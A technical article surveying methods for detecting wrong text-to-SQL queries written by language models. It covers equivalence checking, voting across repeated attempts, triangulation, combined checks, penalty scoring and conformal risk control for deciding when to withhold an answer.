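Here hotel(*t*) is the number of times row *t* appears in the table, and each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. For a single three-star hotel that costs 400, *f*₁ is 2 and *f*₂ is 1, so a database containing only that hotel is a counterexample. The checker handled all 997 pairs of queries that Ding and colleagues took from Spider, including 271 pairs that were not equivalent. The best earlier tool of this kind could handle 716 of the 997 pairs.

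Trying ever larger databases will eventually reveal any difference between two queries. But if the queries are equivalent, the search never finds anything, and no general method can determine when to stop, so the problem is called undecidable. A tool can guarantee that every equivalence it reports is real, or that every difference it reports is real, but it can't also give an answer for every pair of queries.

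A search that finds no difference between two queries up to its limit "proves nothing", according to *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026). The paper gives two queries for the names of VIP customers, one listing each name once and the other listing it once per customer. They agree on every table with one row and differ only when two VIP customers share a name. A search can find that case easily, but some pairs of queries in earlier tests differed only on databases with more than a thousand rows.

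For queries that join tables and count rows, with some kinds of comparison, the same paper proves a limit on how large a database the search must try. If two such queries differ, they do so on some database with at most 2<sup>*w*</sup>|*Q*| rows, where |*Q*| is the number of table references in the query and *w* is the number of columns it reads whose different values produce repeated rows in the result. In the VIP customers example, both numbers are 1, so the limit is two rows. The proof does not cover SQL as a whole.

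*SeQLean* (2026) takes a simpler approach and runs queries on many small random databases. If two queries return different results on one of them, it shrinks that database to a minimal example that a person can check quickly. It can also verify a counterexample that a language model proposes.

### SQLDriller

An equivalence checker needs two queries to compare, but a live assistant has no reference query to check its own against. SQLDriller, a tool described by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency*, therefore has a model write ten more queries for the same request, as different from each other as possible. An equivalence checker compares them with the original query and collects databases on which their results differ. GPT-4 then works out the answer to the request five times on each of these databases,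 and the most common answer counts as the expected one. SQLDriller flags the original query if it returns something else on any database.

In one of their examples, a user wants the name of each aircraft and its number of flights. The original query uses an ordinary join, which drops aircraft that have never flown, while one of the other queries keeps them. The checker finds a database with two aircraft, a Boeing and an Airbus, and a single flight by the Airbus. GPT-4's expected answer lists the Boeing with 0 flights, but the original query leaves it out, which reveals the error. A random sample from a real database could easily include only aircraft that have flown.

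Yang and colleagues built SQLDriller to clean up training data, so they tested it on queries written by people. Of 500 question–query pairs from Spider, 183 were wrong, and SQLDriller flagged 81.4% of the wrong pairs and 11.0% of the correct ones. Of 500 pairs from BIRD, 272 were wrong, and it flagged 76.1% of the wrong pairs and 12.3% of the correct ones. These rates may not hold for an assistant's queries, because current generators make fewer and probably subtler errors than the students who wrote most of Spider.

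SQLDriller missed 99 wrong pairs. For 64 of them, it had no database that exposed the error, mostly because none of the ten extra queries was correct. For the other 35, GPT-4's expected answer happened to match the wrong result. All the false alarms came from wrong expected answers. Improving the search for data would therefore catch more errors, but correct queries would be blocked less often only if the expected answers were more accurate.

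Some of those wrong answers arose because the data looked strange. A solver can choose unrealistic values, and in one database it made a dog 2,147,483,648 years old. GPT-4 treated the age as an obvious error and left the dog out of the average, but the SQL included it. Yang and colleagues now restrict numbers to a sensible range and use ordinary names. They also had to tell the model to answer NULL for a sum over no rows, because it tended to answer 0.

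*DPC* (Li, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses a model instead of a solver to invent the data. The model receives two competing queries and tries to write rows on which their results differ, trying again if the results match. A separate Python program then calculates the expected answer. This avoids arithmetic errors the model could make by working out the answer itself, and writing the solution in another language may avoid some errors, but the same model can still misread the request in both languages.

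Kikot and colleagues object to inventing test data because real databases follow rules that nobody has written down. If every order in the shop has at least one line, a test with an empty order could reject a query that always works in practice. They instead run two competing queries on the real database, trace the rows that made the results differ, and use a few of those rows as a test. In one example, the queries differ only in whether they search for "East Bohemia" or "east Bohemia", and the real rows use the second spelling. A model inventing data from the request alone would probably write "East Bohemia", so the wrong query would pass and the correct one would fail.

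The method did better than the alternatives tested when there were only two or three candidate queries. It shows real rows to a model, which some companies won't allow for customer data. It also works only if the two queries return different results on the real database, so it can't catch an error that doesn't affect the results on current data.

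## Comparing several independent attempts

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request with a different query each time. An assistant can use this variation to check its work by having the generator write several queries, running them all and counting how many return the same result. This check doesn't require anyone to know the right answer beforehand. Li and colleagues, whose DeepEye-SQL system also works this way, call it the most common method of choosing a final query.

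### Taking a vote

*ReToolSQL* (2026), which presents a model trained to query databases, spells out a typical procedure:

1. The model writes 16 queries for the request at a high temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.
2. The system runs them and discards any that fail or return nothing.
3. It groups the remaining queries by result.
4. It returns a query from the largest group.

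The share of attempts in the largest group serves as a confidence score. When this share is low, DeepEye-SQL has a model compare the leading candidates before it picks one. It skips this comparison when the share is high.

The second step can backfire when the correct result is empty, as it is for orders placed in both March and April. The system would discard every correct query, so even a few attempts that had changed the "and" to an "or" would win the vote. *SIRIUS-SQL* (2026) also excludes empty results, but it counts how many individual cells each result shares with the others, so a query that returns one extra column still gets some credit.

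Suppose the generator makes eight attempts at the manager's question. Five contain the faulty join from Query A and return €280, and the other three return the correct €180. The vote selects €280, with 62.5% confidence.

Queries in the same group can also differ in meaning and return the same result by coincidence. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, a study of risk certificates built on agreement, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) found 688 pairs of different Spider questions whose reference queries return identical results on the benchmark's own databases. When they ran the same queries on several databases with different contents, only about three of those pairs still matched.

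### What disagreement proves

If a question has exactly one right answer, two attempts that return different results cannot both be right. Write *e* for the probability that an attempt is wrong and *D* for the probability that two independent attempts differ. They can differ only if the first is wrong, the second is wrong, or both are, so:

*D* ≤ *e* + *e*, and therefore *e* ≥ *D*/2

If two of the eight attempts in the example are drawn at random with replacement, they differ with probability 2 × 5/8 × 3/8 = 30/64, or about 47%. At least one of two differing attempts must be wrong, so the error rate is at least half that, or about 23%. Counting gives a tighter lower bound here, because at most one group can be right and the largest has five members, so at least three of the eight attempts (37.5%) are wrong. The true error rate is 62.5%. Neither calculation identifies the wrong group, since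 neither result would change if €280 were the right answer.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to Python programs in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs it writes independently give different outputs on a randomly generated input. The error is the probability that one of its programs gives a different output from a correct program on such an input. They prove the inequality above, that incoherence is at most twice the error.

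In one study, 16 models wrote ten programs for each of 164 HumanEval tasks and 426 tasks from MBPP, another set of short Python problems. For each task, the study generated 1,000 inputs by altering the benchmark's own test inputs, then compared the outputs of random pairs of programs on them. A task counted as flawed if comparison with a correct program revealed any wrong output, and as detected if any pair of programs gave different outputs.

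| Model | MBPP: average error | MBPP: flawed tasks detected | HumanEval: average error | HumanEval: flawed tasks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40% | 94% | 21% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 72% | 9% | 70% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 27% | 48% | 6% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 27% | 40% | 6% | 28% |
| Average of all 16 | 30% | 69% | 11% | 66% |

The paper summarizes this as finding two-thirds of incorrect programs, although the rates are measured per task. The low detection rates for the two Claude models matter more for a company today. Both models had low error rates, but when they got a task wrong, they tended to make the same mistake every time. Not every accurate model does this, since DeepSeek-R1 made the fewest errors on MBPP and the method still detected 65% of its flawed tasks.

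Agreement among the programs is only mildly reassuring. On tasks where they all agreed, the average error was still 19% on MBPP and 5% on HumanEval.

Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, which follows from the theorem because a model that never errs on a task never disagrees with itself. The false rejection rate can still be above zero. If seven attempts return the correct answer of €180 and one returns €280, the alarm is justified because one attempt is wrong, but an assistant that withholds its answer after every alarm would block the correct €180.

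Comparing more attempts reveals more disagreement, with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task detected 40% of the flawed tasks, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. The whole run cost $9 with ten programs per task and $44 with fifty. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection from 54% to 81% at almost no extra cost. Increasing the number of test inputs from 100 to 10,000 raised detection by only about six percentage points.

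Faults are harder to detect in a query than in a program, because the assistant normally runs the query on only one input, the current database. Running all eight attempts on a few invented databases as well would reveal differences between queries that happen to return the same result on the current data.

### When the attempts share a mistake

If all eight attempts had returned €280, the lower limit on the error rate would be zero and the true rate 100%. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, measured how common such agreement is with GPT-5.1. The model answered each question five times, and the user would see the first answer. These are the answers that at least four of the five attempts supported, counting the first:

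| Benchmark | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Spider | 849 of 910 (93%) | 40 of 73 (55%) |
| BIRD | 970 of 1,175 (83%) | 107 of 249 (43%) |

A checker that required four matching attempts out of five would let through about half of the wrong answers. Agreement alone had an AUROC of about 0.75, higher than in Richardson's test with an older generator. It also outperformed the original score from the system that Venkat and Anjali were testing. They founded the company behind that system, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate how well agreement worked. Another model, GPT-5.4, decided which answers were correct, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

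Every attempt is likely to make the same mistake in this invented example, which is modeled on cases from practice. Someone asks how many sites in a state hold a certain chemical. A sensible query counts the rows whose location column names the state and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because the organization stopped filling in that column years ago and now records the state in the first part of each site's identifier.

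Extra attempts do not help in such cases. If the generator writes the faulty join 62.5% of the time, a vote among nine attempts gives the wrong revenue about 78% of the time, and a vote among 101 does so more than 99% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of stable preference for one wrong answer accounts for most of the agreement behind wrong majorities, though it studied science and mathematics questions, not code. The preference explained nearly all of the agreement for five open-weight models. For GPT-4.1, it explained 81–93% on multiple-choice science questions and 59–78% on competition mathematics.

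A second model from another developer may have different tendencies. Venkat and Anjali had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each Spider question once. Its result differed from GPT-5.1's in 28% of cases, and GPT-5.1 was right in 81% of those cases, compared with 93% overall. These figures imply that rejecting every answer on which the two models differ would catch about 70% of the wrong answers but block about a quarter of the correct ones. A less strict approach is to use the second model only to rank answers with equal support from the first, which raised AUROC from 0.75 to 0.80.

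Different models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that their errors overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Checking one model's answer against another's may therefore become less useful as models improve.

### Solving the problem in reverse

Another way to separate shared mistakes is to change the problem. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite a task so that solving it takes a different algorithm, then check the two versions' solutions against each other.

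For example, one program might assign each order date to a reporting month, while a second does the reverse and lists all the dates in a given month. If the first program wrongly assigns 1 April to March, the two match only if the second also lists 1 April under March. A model that makes this mistake in one program is less likely to make exactly the same mistake in the other.

Each possible mistake in one version must correspond to exactly one mistake in the other. Otherwise, a loose check could accept many different wrong programs. The reverse program returns a list because several inputs can produce the same output, just as several dates fall in March.

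This can beat a vote. Suppose the generator is right 30% of the time, makes one mistake 50% of the time and makes another 20% of the time. Two matching attempts at the original task are then correct with probability 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²), or 24%. Now suppose the reverse task is equally hard, but each task's common mistake corresponds to the other's rare one. If an attempt at the original task matches an attempt at the reverse task, the pair is correct with probability 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 31%. Dai and colleagues prove that a suitable transformation always gives such an improvement on average if it changes the frequency of mistakes more than that of correct answers.

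The method was tested with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 175 recent programming-contest problems, with 30 solutions per problem. A program that matched a reverse solution was about 16 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that passed the best rival check.

The triangulation tool also decides when to withhold an answer. It raised selective accuracy by about 7 points (95% interval 2.5 to 12.6) over a majority rule, which answers only if at least half of the attempts behave alike. The tool also withheld more answers, which may account for part of that gain. But caution doesn't explain all of it, because with GPT-4o the tool found correct programs for five problems on which the majority rule gave no answer. The benefit was less clear for Gemini. In repeated runs on 50 problems, the majority rule made the right decision (a correct answer or a justified refusal) 73%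 of the time, compared with 70% for triangulation.

In about two-thirds of its failures, the method chose no program even though a correct one was available. Most of these failures happened because the model could not solve the transformed task. Half of the wrong choices came from a mistake shared by both solutions, often because the model had built the reverse program around its forward solution.

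The method suits self-contained functions better than business queries. The revenue question cannot practically be reversed, because many combinations of orders could add up to €180. Asking for a list of the orders behind the total and adding them up separately might serve the same purpose, though Dai and colleagues did not test this.

### Requests with several right answers

Inferring errors from disagreement between attempts assumes that the question has a single right answer. "Name a European customer who ordered in March" may have dozens. Suppose six of ten attempts name six different valid customers, and the other four make the same mistake and name the same wrong one. The disagreement doesn't prove that any attempt is wrong, and the wrong customer wins with four votes, against one for each valid customer.

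Dai and colleagues call such requests inexact, meaning they leave open a detail the user doesn't care about, so the assistant can return any valid answer. A split between €180 and €160 is different, because the user cares how refunds are treated, and no voting method can settle that.

Their solution for inexact tasks, which can have more than one correct answer, adds a third program that lists every valid answer for a given input. They first check this list against a reverse program, then accept a solution only if its answer is on the list. One example task is to replace each question mark in a string with a letter so that the letters of a second string appear in it in order. For "??" and "a", both "aa" and "ab" are correct. GPT-4o solved this task only 7% of the time and made its most common mistake 23% of the time, so voting would have selected the mistake. The three-way check selected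 the correct program.

On 31 contest problems of this kind, the method's selective accuracy was about 30 points higher than a simple vote's and about 10 points higher than the majority rule's. With so few problems, the 10-point difference could be due to chance.

### Finding an input on which rivals differ

When attempts disagree, the assistant can also try to work out which group is right. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2026), in *ExPairT-LLM*, describe a tournament for this:

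1. Run all the candidate programs on a few inputs and group them by output.
2. For every pair of groups, show a model the inputs and both sets of outputs, and ask which set fits the task better. The group with the most wins goes through.
3. Ask the model whether the programs in the winning group are equivalent and, if not, for an input on which two of them differ.
4. Run both programs on that input. If their outputs do differ, split the group and hold another round.

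In one example, the task is to return the length of a string. A correct program returns 6 for "Banana", but so does a program that always returns 6. The model suggests the input "Apple", which distinguishes the two because the correct program returns 5 and the other still returns 6.

For the revenue query, the previous section's €100 order with two lines would serve the same purpose. Choosing between €200 and €100 for that order is much easier than between €280 and €180.

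When older models wrote 25 candidates per task and OpenAI's o1-mini judged them, the method chose a correct program for 79% to 94% of tasks, on average 13 points more than the best earlier method. Success on HumanEval fell by 24.6 points when Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the tournament with a vote for the largest group, and by 7.7 points when they removed the search for distinguishing inputs. The judge was stronger than the models that wrote the programs, which probably helped. But the method also worked when one model did everything. With ten candidates per task, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate from 71% to 93% on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems.

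These rates exclude tasks for which no candidate was correct. An assistant will also face such tasks, and the tournament always selects a candidate, even when all of them are wrong. For example, if all eight attempts wrongly returned €280, the tournament would return €280 too.

The closest counterpart for SQL is DPC, the method from the previous section that tests two competing queries on invented rows. It takes one query from each of the two largest groups. Li and colleagues tested it on 500 BIRD questions with five attempts each, using a small Qwen model. DPC corrected 21.4% of the cases in which the majority was wrong and lost 3% of those in which the majority was right. These percentages fit the totals only if the 21.4% counts just the questions with a correct query among the five attempts, which would mean about 12 answers gained and 7 lost. With GPT-5, accuracy rose from 49.4% with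 a majority vote to 51.2% with DPC.

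## Combining checks and deciding when to withhold an answer

Every check described so far lets some wrong queries through and blocks some correct ones. An assistant can run several on the same query, but it then needs a rule for when they disagree and must decide how much doubt is enough to withhold an answer. The most direct evidence on combining checks comes from Alrashed and colleagues at Google, who ran three of them on the same benchmarks.

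### Three checks compared

Measuring both error rates requires correct and wrong queries, but text-to-SQL benchmarks contain only queries that are supposed to be correct. Queries broken at random would be too easy to catch, so Alrashed and colleagues collected real mistakes. They had a strong generator write a query for each question in Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA (a smaller benchmark built on eight databases from the data-science site Kaggle). They labeled a query correct if it returned the same result as the reference query, and wrong otherwise. They also used the reference queries as correct examples. By this standard, the generator got 41% of the BIRD questions wrong, 43% of the KaggleDBQA questions and 17% of the Spider questions.

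The three checks were direct critique, reverse translation and synthetic execution. All three used Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the differences between them come from the method. In direct critique, the model judges in a single call whether the query is correct.

| Check | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% |
| Reverse translation | 65.8% | 15.8% |
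| Synthetic execution | 59.5% | 16.9% |

Each check misses more than half of the wrong queries. Direct critique blocks few correct queries, mainly because it blocks few queries overall. Synthetic execution catches the most wrong queries, about 40%, but also blocks one in six correct ones. Faulty reference queries in the benchmarks inflate that one-in-six rate.

The rates also vary a lot between databases. Synthetic execution let through 35% of the wrong queries for BIRD's hardest questions and 74% for Spider's hardest. The rates follow no clear pattern by difficulty, so a company can't predict from these averages how well a check will work on its own data.

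### Requiring every check to pass, or only one

The strict way to combine checks is to show an answer only if the query passes every check. This catches more wrong queries, but it also rejects a correct query that fails even one check. The lenient way is to show the answer if the query passes at least one check, which rejects fewer correct queries but lets through more wrong ones.

If two checks make their mistakes independently, their separate rates are enough to predict the result. With false acceptance rates *f*₁ and *f*₂ and false rejection rates *r*₁ and *r*₂:

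| Rule | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both must accept | *f*₁*f*₂ | 1 − (1 − *r*₁)(1 − *r*₂) |
| Either may accept | 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) | *r*₁*r*₂ |

These are the rates that Alrashed and colleagues measured for the main combinations:

| Combination | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse translation and critique | 60.3% | 16.7% |
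| Synthetic execution and critique | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Reverse translation and synthetic execution | 40.2% | 30.5% |
| All three must accept | 36.4% | 32.6% |
| Any one of the three may accept | 91.4% | 1.2% |

The strictest rule catches 63.6% of the wrong queries, which is the source of the often-quoted figure that the method flags 64% of errors. This rule also blocks about a third of the correct queries. Reverse translation and synthetic execution together catch only about 60% of the wrong queries. Reaching 64% also requires direct critique, although Alrashed and colleagues credit the figure to the first two checks in their conclusion.

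Reverse translation and synthetic execution are nearly independent. If they were fully independent, 39% of wrong queries (0.658 × 0.595) would get past both, and the measured figure is 40.2%. At least one of the two would flag 30.0% of correct queries, compared with a measured 30.5%. This makes sense because one check depends on how a model describes the query and the other on what the query returns, even though both use the same model.

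Direct critique and reverse translation overlap more in the wrong queries they miss. If the two checks were independent, 51% of wrong queries would get past both, but 60.3% did. Both depend on a model reading the SQL, so a condition that the model overlooks in one check is easy to overlook in the other. A company choosing a second check would do better with one that works differently from the first.

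These comparisons are only approximate. Critique and synthetic execution together block 25.0% of correct queries, more than the sum of their separate rates (23.1%), so the rates cannot all come from the same queries. The paper also reports how many requests each check lets the assistant answer, and those figures imply slightly different false acceptance rates, about 71% for reverse translation and 55% for synthetic execution. Their product is still 39%, so these two checks are nearly independent under either set of figures.

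Alrashed and colleagues read 40 queries checked by both reverse translation and synthetic execution to see what kinds of errors remain, ten for each combination of right or wrong and accepted or rejected. The wrong queries that were accepted mostly left out a requested column or used a filter that was too broad, for example because an "and" had become an "or". A user who asked for lap times will notice that they are missing, but cannot tell from a total that it includes too many rows. Synthetic execution can catch the broad filter only if the invented data include a row that meets exactly one of the two conditions.

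The correct queries that the checks wrongly rejected tended to be unusual. Some found a maximum directly where the reference query sorted the rows and took the first. Others skipped blank values, although the question had not asked for this. A generator that writes careful queries may therefore trigger more false alarms than one that writes plain ones.

### What the strict rule does to 1,000 requests

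The generator in this study answered 73% of requests correctly. Out of 1,000 requests, it would write 730 correct queries and 270 wrong ones. If all three checks must accept:

- the assistant shows 0.364 × 270, or about 100, wrong answers and stops about 170
- it withholds 0.326 × 730, or about 240, right answers and shows about 490

The assistant now answers 59% of requests, and 83% of its answers are correct, up from 73%. Most of the answers it withholds are also correct, so a user who knew this might reasonably want to see them.

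Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Count a right answer as worth 1, a withheld answer as 0 and a wrong answer as −*c*. Using the symbols from the first section, where *a* is the share of correct queries, *f* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the average score per request is:

without checks: *a* − *c*(1 − *a*)

with checks: *a*(1 − *r*) − *c*(1 − *a*)*f*

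The second is higher than the first when

*c* > *ar* / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)]

For the strict rule this is (0.73 × 0.326) / (0.27 × 0.636), or about 1.4. If a right answer saves someone half an hour, the checks are worth having if a wrong answer does more harm than losing about 42 minutes. A wrong revenue figure in a budget will usually do far more harm than that, while a wrong figure in a casual chat may do none.

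However, the three checks together should also be compared with direct critique alone, which is harder to improve on than having no checks. Direct critique withholds only about 45 right answers and stops about 60 wrong ones, so it is worth using if a wrong answer does at least three-quarters as much harm as a right one does good. Using all three checks instead stops about 110 more wrong answers but withholds about 190 more right ones, which is worthwhile only if *c* is above 1.7.

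A more accurate generator changes the calculation much more. Suppose it is right 95% of the time, the accuracy Anthropic reports for its own assistant, and the checks keep the same error rates. The strict rule would then withhold about 310 right answers per 1,000 requests to stop about 32 wrong ones, which requires *c* to be nearly 10. Direct critique would withhold 59 to stop 11, which requires *c* to be above 5. The error rates would not stay exactly the same, and the faulty reference queries make the checks look worse than they are. But as the generator improves, a check has fewer errors to catch and can withhold more right answers, so it is worth keeping only if it blocks very few correct queries.

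### Scoring with a penalty

This scoring method comes from *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which half of the test questions have no correct query. An assistant gets 1 point for a correct query or for declining a question that can't be answered, 0 for declining an answerable question, and −*c* for any wrong query. Lee and colleagues report results for *c* = 0, 10 and *N*, where *N* is the number of test questions. When *c* = *N*, one wrong query outweighs correct handling of every other question.

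A system that declines everything scores 50 out of 100 whatever the penalty *c*, because half of the questions should be declined. At *c* = 10, only two of 56 results were above 50, and one of those came from a system that answered almost nothing. These were 2024 models, and current ones would do better, but the results show that a system that looks useful without a penalty can look harmful under a heavy one. On a set of questions about flights, one system scored 88.9 with no penalty and −2.5 with a penalty of 10. Adding a critique step lowered the first score to 54.5 and raised the second to 51.4.

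Alrashed and colleagues score their own combinations with a simpler version, in which withholding an answer always scores 0. The table gives the combinations' scores per 100 requests for *c* = 1 and *c* = 2. The scores for *c* = 10 can be calculated from the same coverage and accuracy figures.

| Rule | Coverage | Selective accuracy | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 73.0% | 45.9 | 18.9 | −197 |
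| Critique | 89.5% | 76.4% | 47.3 | 26.2 | −143 |
| Synthetic execution or critique | 94.2% | 75.4% | 47.9 | 24.7 | −161 |
| Synthetic execution and critique | 67.5% | 81.1% | 42.0 | 29.2 | −73 |
| All three | 59.2% | 83.1% | 39.2 | 29.2 | −51 |

At *c* = 1 the lenient rules score highest. At *c* = 2 the strict rule ties with the combination of synthetic execution and critique, which lets the assistant answer more requests and doesn't need reverse translation. At *c* = 10 every rule in the table scores lower than an assistant that never answers. Under the strict rule, 83.1% of answers are correct, so its score is positive only while *c* is below 83.1/16.9, or about 4.9.

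Alrashed and colleagues advise against ranking systems by a single score of this kind, because *c* differs so much between uses, and recommend reporting coverage and selective accuracy separately. That is sensible for a research paper, but a company that deploys an assistant has to choose a value of *c*, even if it never states one, because every rule for withholding answers implies a value.

A withheld answer also scores zero. That is about right if the user can rephrase the request or ask an analyst, but if the user can otherwise only guess, withholding a correct answer does some harm. The wording of the refusal also matters, because the request may have been fine and the generator may have failed to translate it.

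### Choosing a cut-off from past queries

Many checkers return a score instead of a verdict. If the score is a well-calibrated probability *p* that the query is correct, the penalty determines the cut-off. Answering is worth *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

The assistant should answer if the query is at least 67% likely to be correct when *c* = 2, or at least 91% likely when *c* = 10. One assistant could use different cut-offs for different purposes, such as a low one for exploring data and a high one for figures in a report.

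Most raw scores are not calibrated, as GPT-4o-mini's stated confidence in its own queries showed. The alternative is to ignore what the score is supposed to mean and choose the cut-off from experience:

1. Collect past requests and have someone label the generated queries as right or wrong.
2. Split them into two halves.
3. On the first half, find the lowest cut-off at which the error rate among the answered requests meets the target.
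4. Apply that cut-off to the second half, and report the coverage and error rate found there.

The fourth step matters because the search in the third step tends to pick cut-offs that had low error rates by chance. If only 20 of the past requests score above some cut-off and one of their queries is wrong, the measured error rate is 5%, but the rate on new requests could easily be 15%.

Richardson's test with all signals combined followed this procedure. With a target of at most 20% errors, the assistant answered 9% of the held-out questions and got 14% of those answers wrong. With a target of at most 40%, it answered 58% and got 38% of those wrong. Both error rates met their targets, but the procedure does not guarantee this.

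### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way of choosing the cut-off that comes with a guarantee. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced it for machine-learning models in general in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). It needs no assumption about how the checker works or whether its scores are calibrated.

The method starts with a loss, a number that measures how badly the assistant did on a request. Here the loss is 1 if the assistant gives a wrong answer and 0 if it gives a right answer or withholds one. Suppose there are *n* labeled past requests and the company wants the average loss to be at most α. Write R̂(λ) for the average loss on the past requests when the cut-off is λ. The method picks the lowest λ for which

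[*n* / (*n* + 1)] R̂(λ) + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1/(*n* + 1) amounts to counting the next request as a wrong answer. With 999 past requests and α = 10%, the condition becomes (number of wrong answers + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.10, so the assistant uses the lowest cut-off at which at most 99 of the 999 requests get a wrong answer. With fewer than nine past requests, no cut-off meets the condition at this α, and the assistant has to withhold every answer.

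The guarantee is that the expected loss on the next request is at most α. It rests on two conditions:

- The past requests and the next one must be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. This holds if they are all random draws from the same stream of requests.
- Raising the cut-off must never increase the loss on any request. This holds here because a higher cut-off can only turn an answer into a withheld answer.

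The guarantee is also an average in two ways. It averages over the past requests the company happened to label, so an unlucky sample can produce a cut-off that is too low. It also averages over all kinds of requests, so an assistant can meet a 10% target overall while getting 2% of simple counts and 40% of growth rates wrong.

In their study of risk certificates built on agreement, Liu and colleagues applied the method to text-to-SQL. Their assistant wrote 50 queries per question and used the share in the largest group of agreeing queries as its score. They set the cut-off on half of 508 Spider questions, with a target of 10% wrong answers, then tested it on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. For two models they examined closely, the assistant gave wrong answers to 9.9% and 9.8% of the held-out questions, consistent with the method's guarantee.

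Those figures used the benchmark's own labels, which are based on execution accuracy. When two SQL experts judged the answers without seeing the labels, the rates were 20.0% and 17.2%. The mathematics was sound in both cases, but the method only controls errors as the labels define them, so a company that labels its past queries carelessly will get a guarantee about the wrong errors.

### Errors per request and errors per answer

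A 10% error target can limit either the share of all requests that get a wrong answer, as the method above does, or the share of delivered answers that are wrong. A user who has just received an answer cares about the second.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) also distinguishes between the total risk over all the predictions someone uses and the risk of each one. Which of the two to limit depends on what the predictions are for.

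The strict rule from earlier shows how far apart the two can be. It gives about 100 wrong answers per 1,000 requests, which is 10% of requests. But it answers only 592 of them, so 17% of its answers are wrong, or about one in six. In general:

errors per answer = errors per request / coverage

An assistant that answers only 100 of 1,000 requests and gets every answer wrong still meets a target of 10% errors per request. A company that tells its staff "at most 10% errors" should mean errors per answer, because staff will understand it that way.

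The original method can't simply switch to this target, because raising the cut-off can increase the error rate among answers. Suppose the assistant answers ten requests and gets one wrong, an error rate of 10%. If a higher cut-off withholds five of the right answers, the rate rises to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can miss its target by almost any amount when raising the cut-off can increase the loss.

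*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adapts the method to errors per answer by changing the loss. A wrong answer still counts as 1 and a right answer as 0, but a withheld answer counts as α instead of 0. The average loss is then at most α exactly when the error rate among the answers given is at most α. For the strict rule with α = 10%, the average loss is (100 + 408 × 0.1) / 1,000, or about 14%, so the rule fails the test it passed under the old loss.

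This loss can still rise when the cut-off does, so the guarantee has to allow for some instability. Rank the past requests by score, and let *K* be the largest number of places that the cut-off moves when any single request is removed. Then:

selective accuracy ≥ 1 − α − 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[*K*] / (*n* + 1)

With 999 past requests, α = 10% and an average *K* of 5, the last term is 0.9 percentage points, so the guarantee is 89.1% instead of 90%. Angelopoulos expects *K* to be small when the score ranks queries reasonably well, and a company can estimate *K* by resampling its past requests.

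Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, also limits errors per answer, but with a stated level of confidence instead of on average. The procedure starts at the strictest cut-off and works down. At each one it adds a safety margin to the observed error rate, and it stops at the first cut-off where the sum exceeds the target. In the simplest version, with *m* answered requests and a probability δ of being wrong, the margin is

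√( ln(2/δ) / (2*m*) )

For 90% confidence and 200 answered requests, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so certifying a 10% error rate allows at most 2 wrong answers. With 1,000 answered requests, the margin falls to 3.9 points, which allows 61. Kotte compares this margin with two tighter ones. At strict targets, certification succeeded for only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and target even with the better one, compared with 51 for the simplest margin. The tasks included extracting names and answering factual questions, but not SQL.

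Richardson tried a similar guarantee on database queries. It certified nothing at target error rates of 20% or 30%. At 40%, the assistant could answer only 16% of questions, compared with 58% without the guarantee. This was an especially hard case because the generator was so inaccurate.

### The least that any checker must withhold

Some targets are out of reach without withholding a lot of answers, however good the checker is. Suppose the generator is wrong 27% of the time and the company wants at most 10% of the answers it gives to be wrong. The ideal checker withholds only wrong answers, and no more of them than it has to. If it withholds a share *w* of all answers, the error rate among the rest is

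(0.27 − *w*) / (1 − *w*)

Setting this to 0.10 and solving gives

*w* = (0.27 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 19%

Out of 1,000 requests, the assistant would show all 730 right answers and 81 wrong ones, and withhold 189. Kotte proves that, in general, if the generator's error rate is μ and the target error rate is α, any method must withhold at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of its answers. Only a score that ranks the wrong answers below the right ones can reach this minimum.

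Under the strict rule, 17% of the answers shown to the user are wrong. By the same formula, a perfect checker could reach that error rate by withholding 12% of answers, but the strict rule withholds 41%. Most of the difference is correct answers that the checks blocked by mistake, so a better score could recover many of them. Only a better generator can reduce the 12%, because those answers are wrong.

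It is therefore worth measuring the generator's error rate before building any checks. If the rate is 27% and the company wants 2%, it has to withhold at least a quarter of answers, and probably far more. If the rate is 5%, it has to withhold at least 3%, but a checker may not be able to find those few wrong answers without blocking many right ones.

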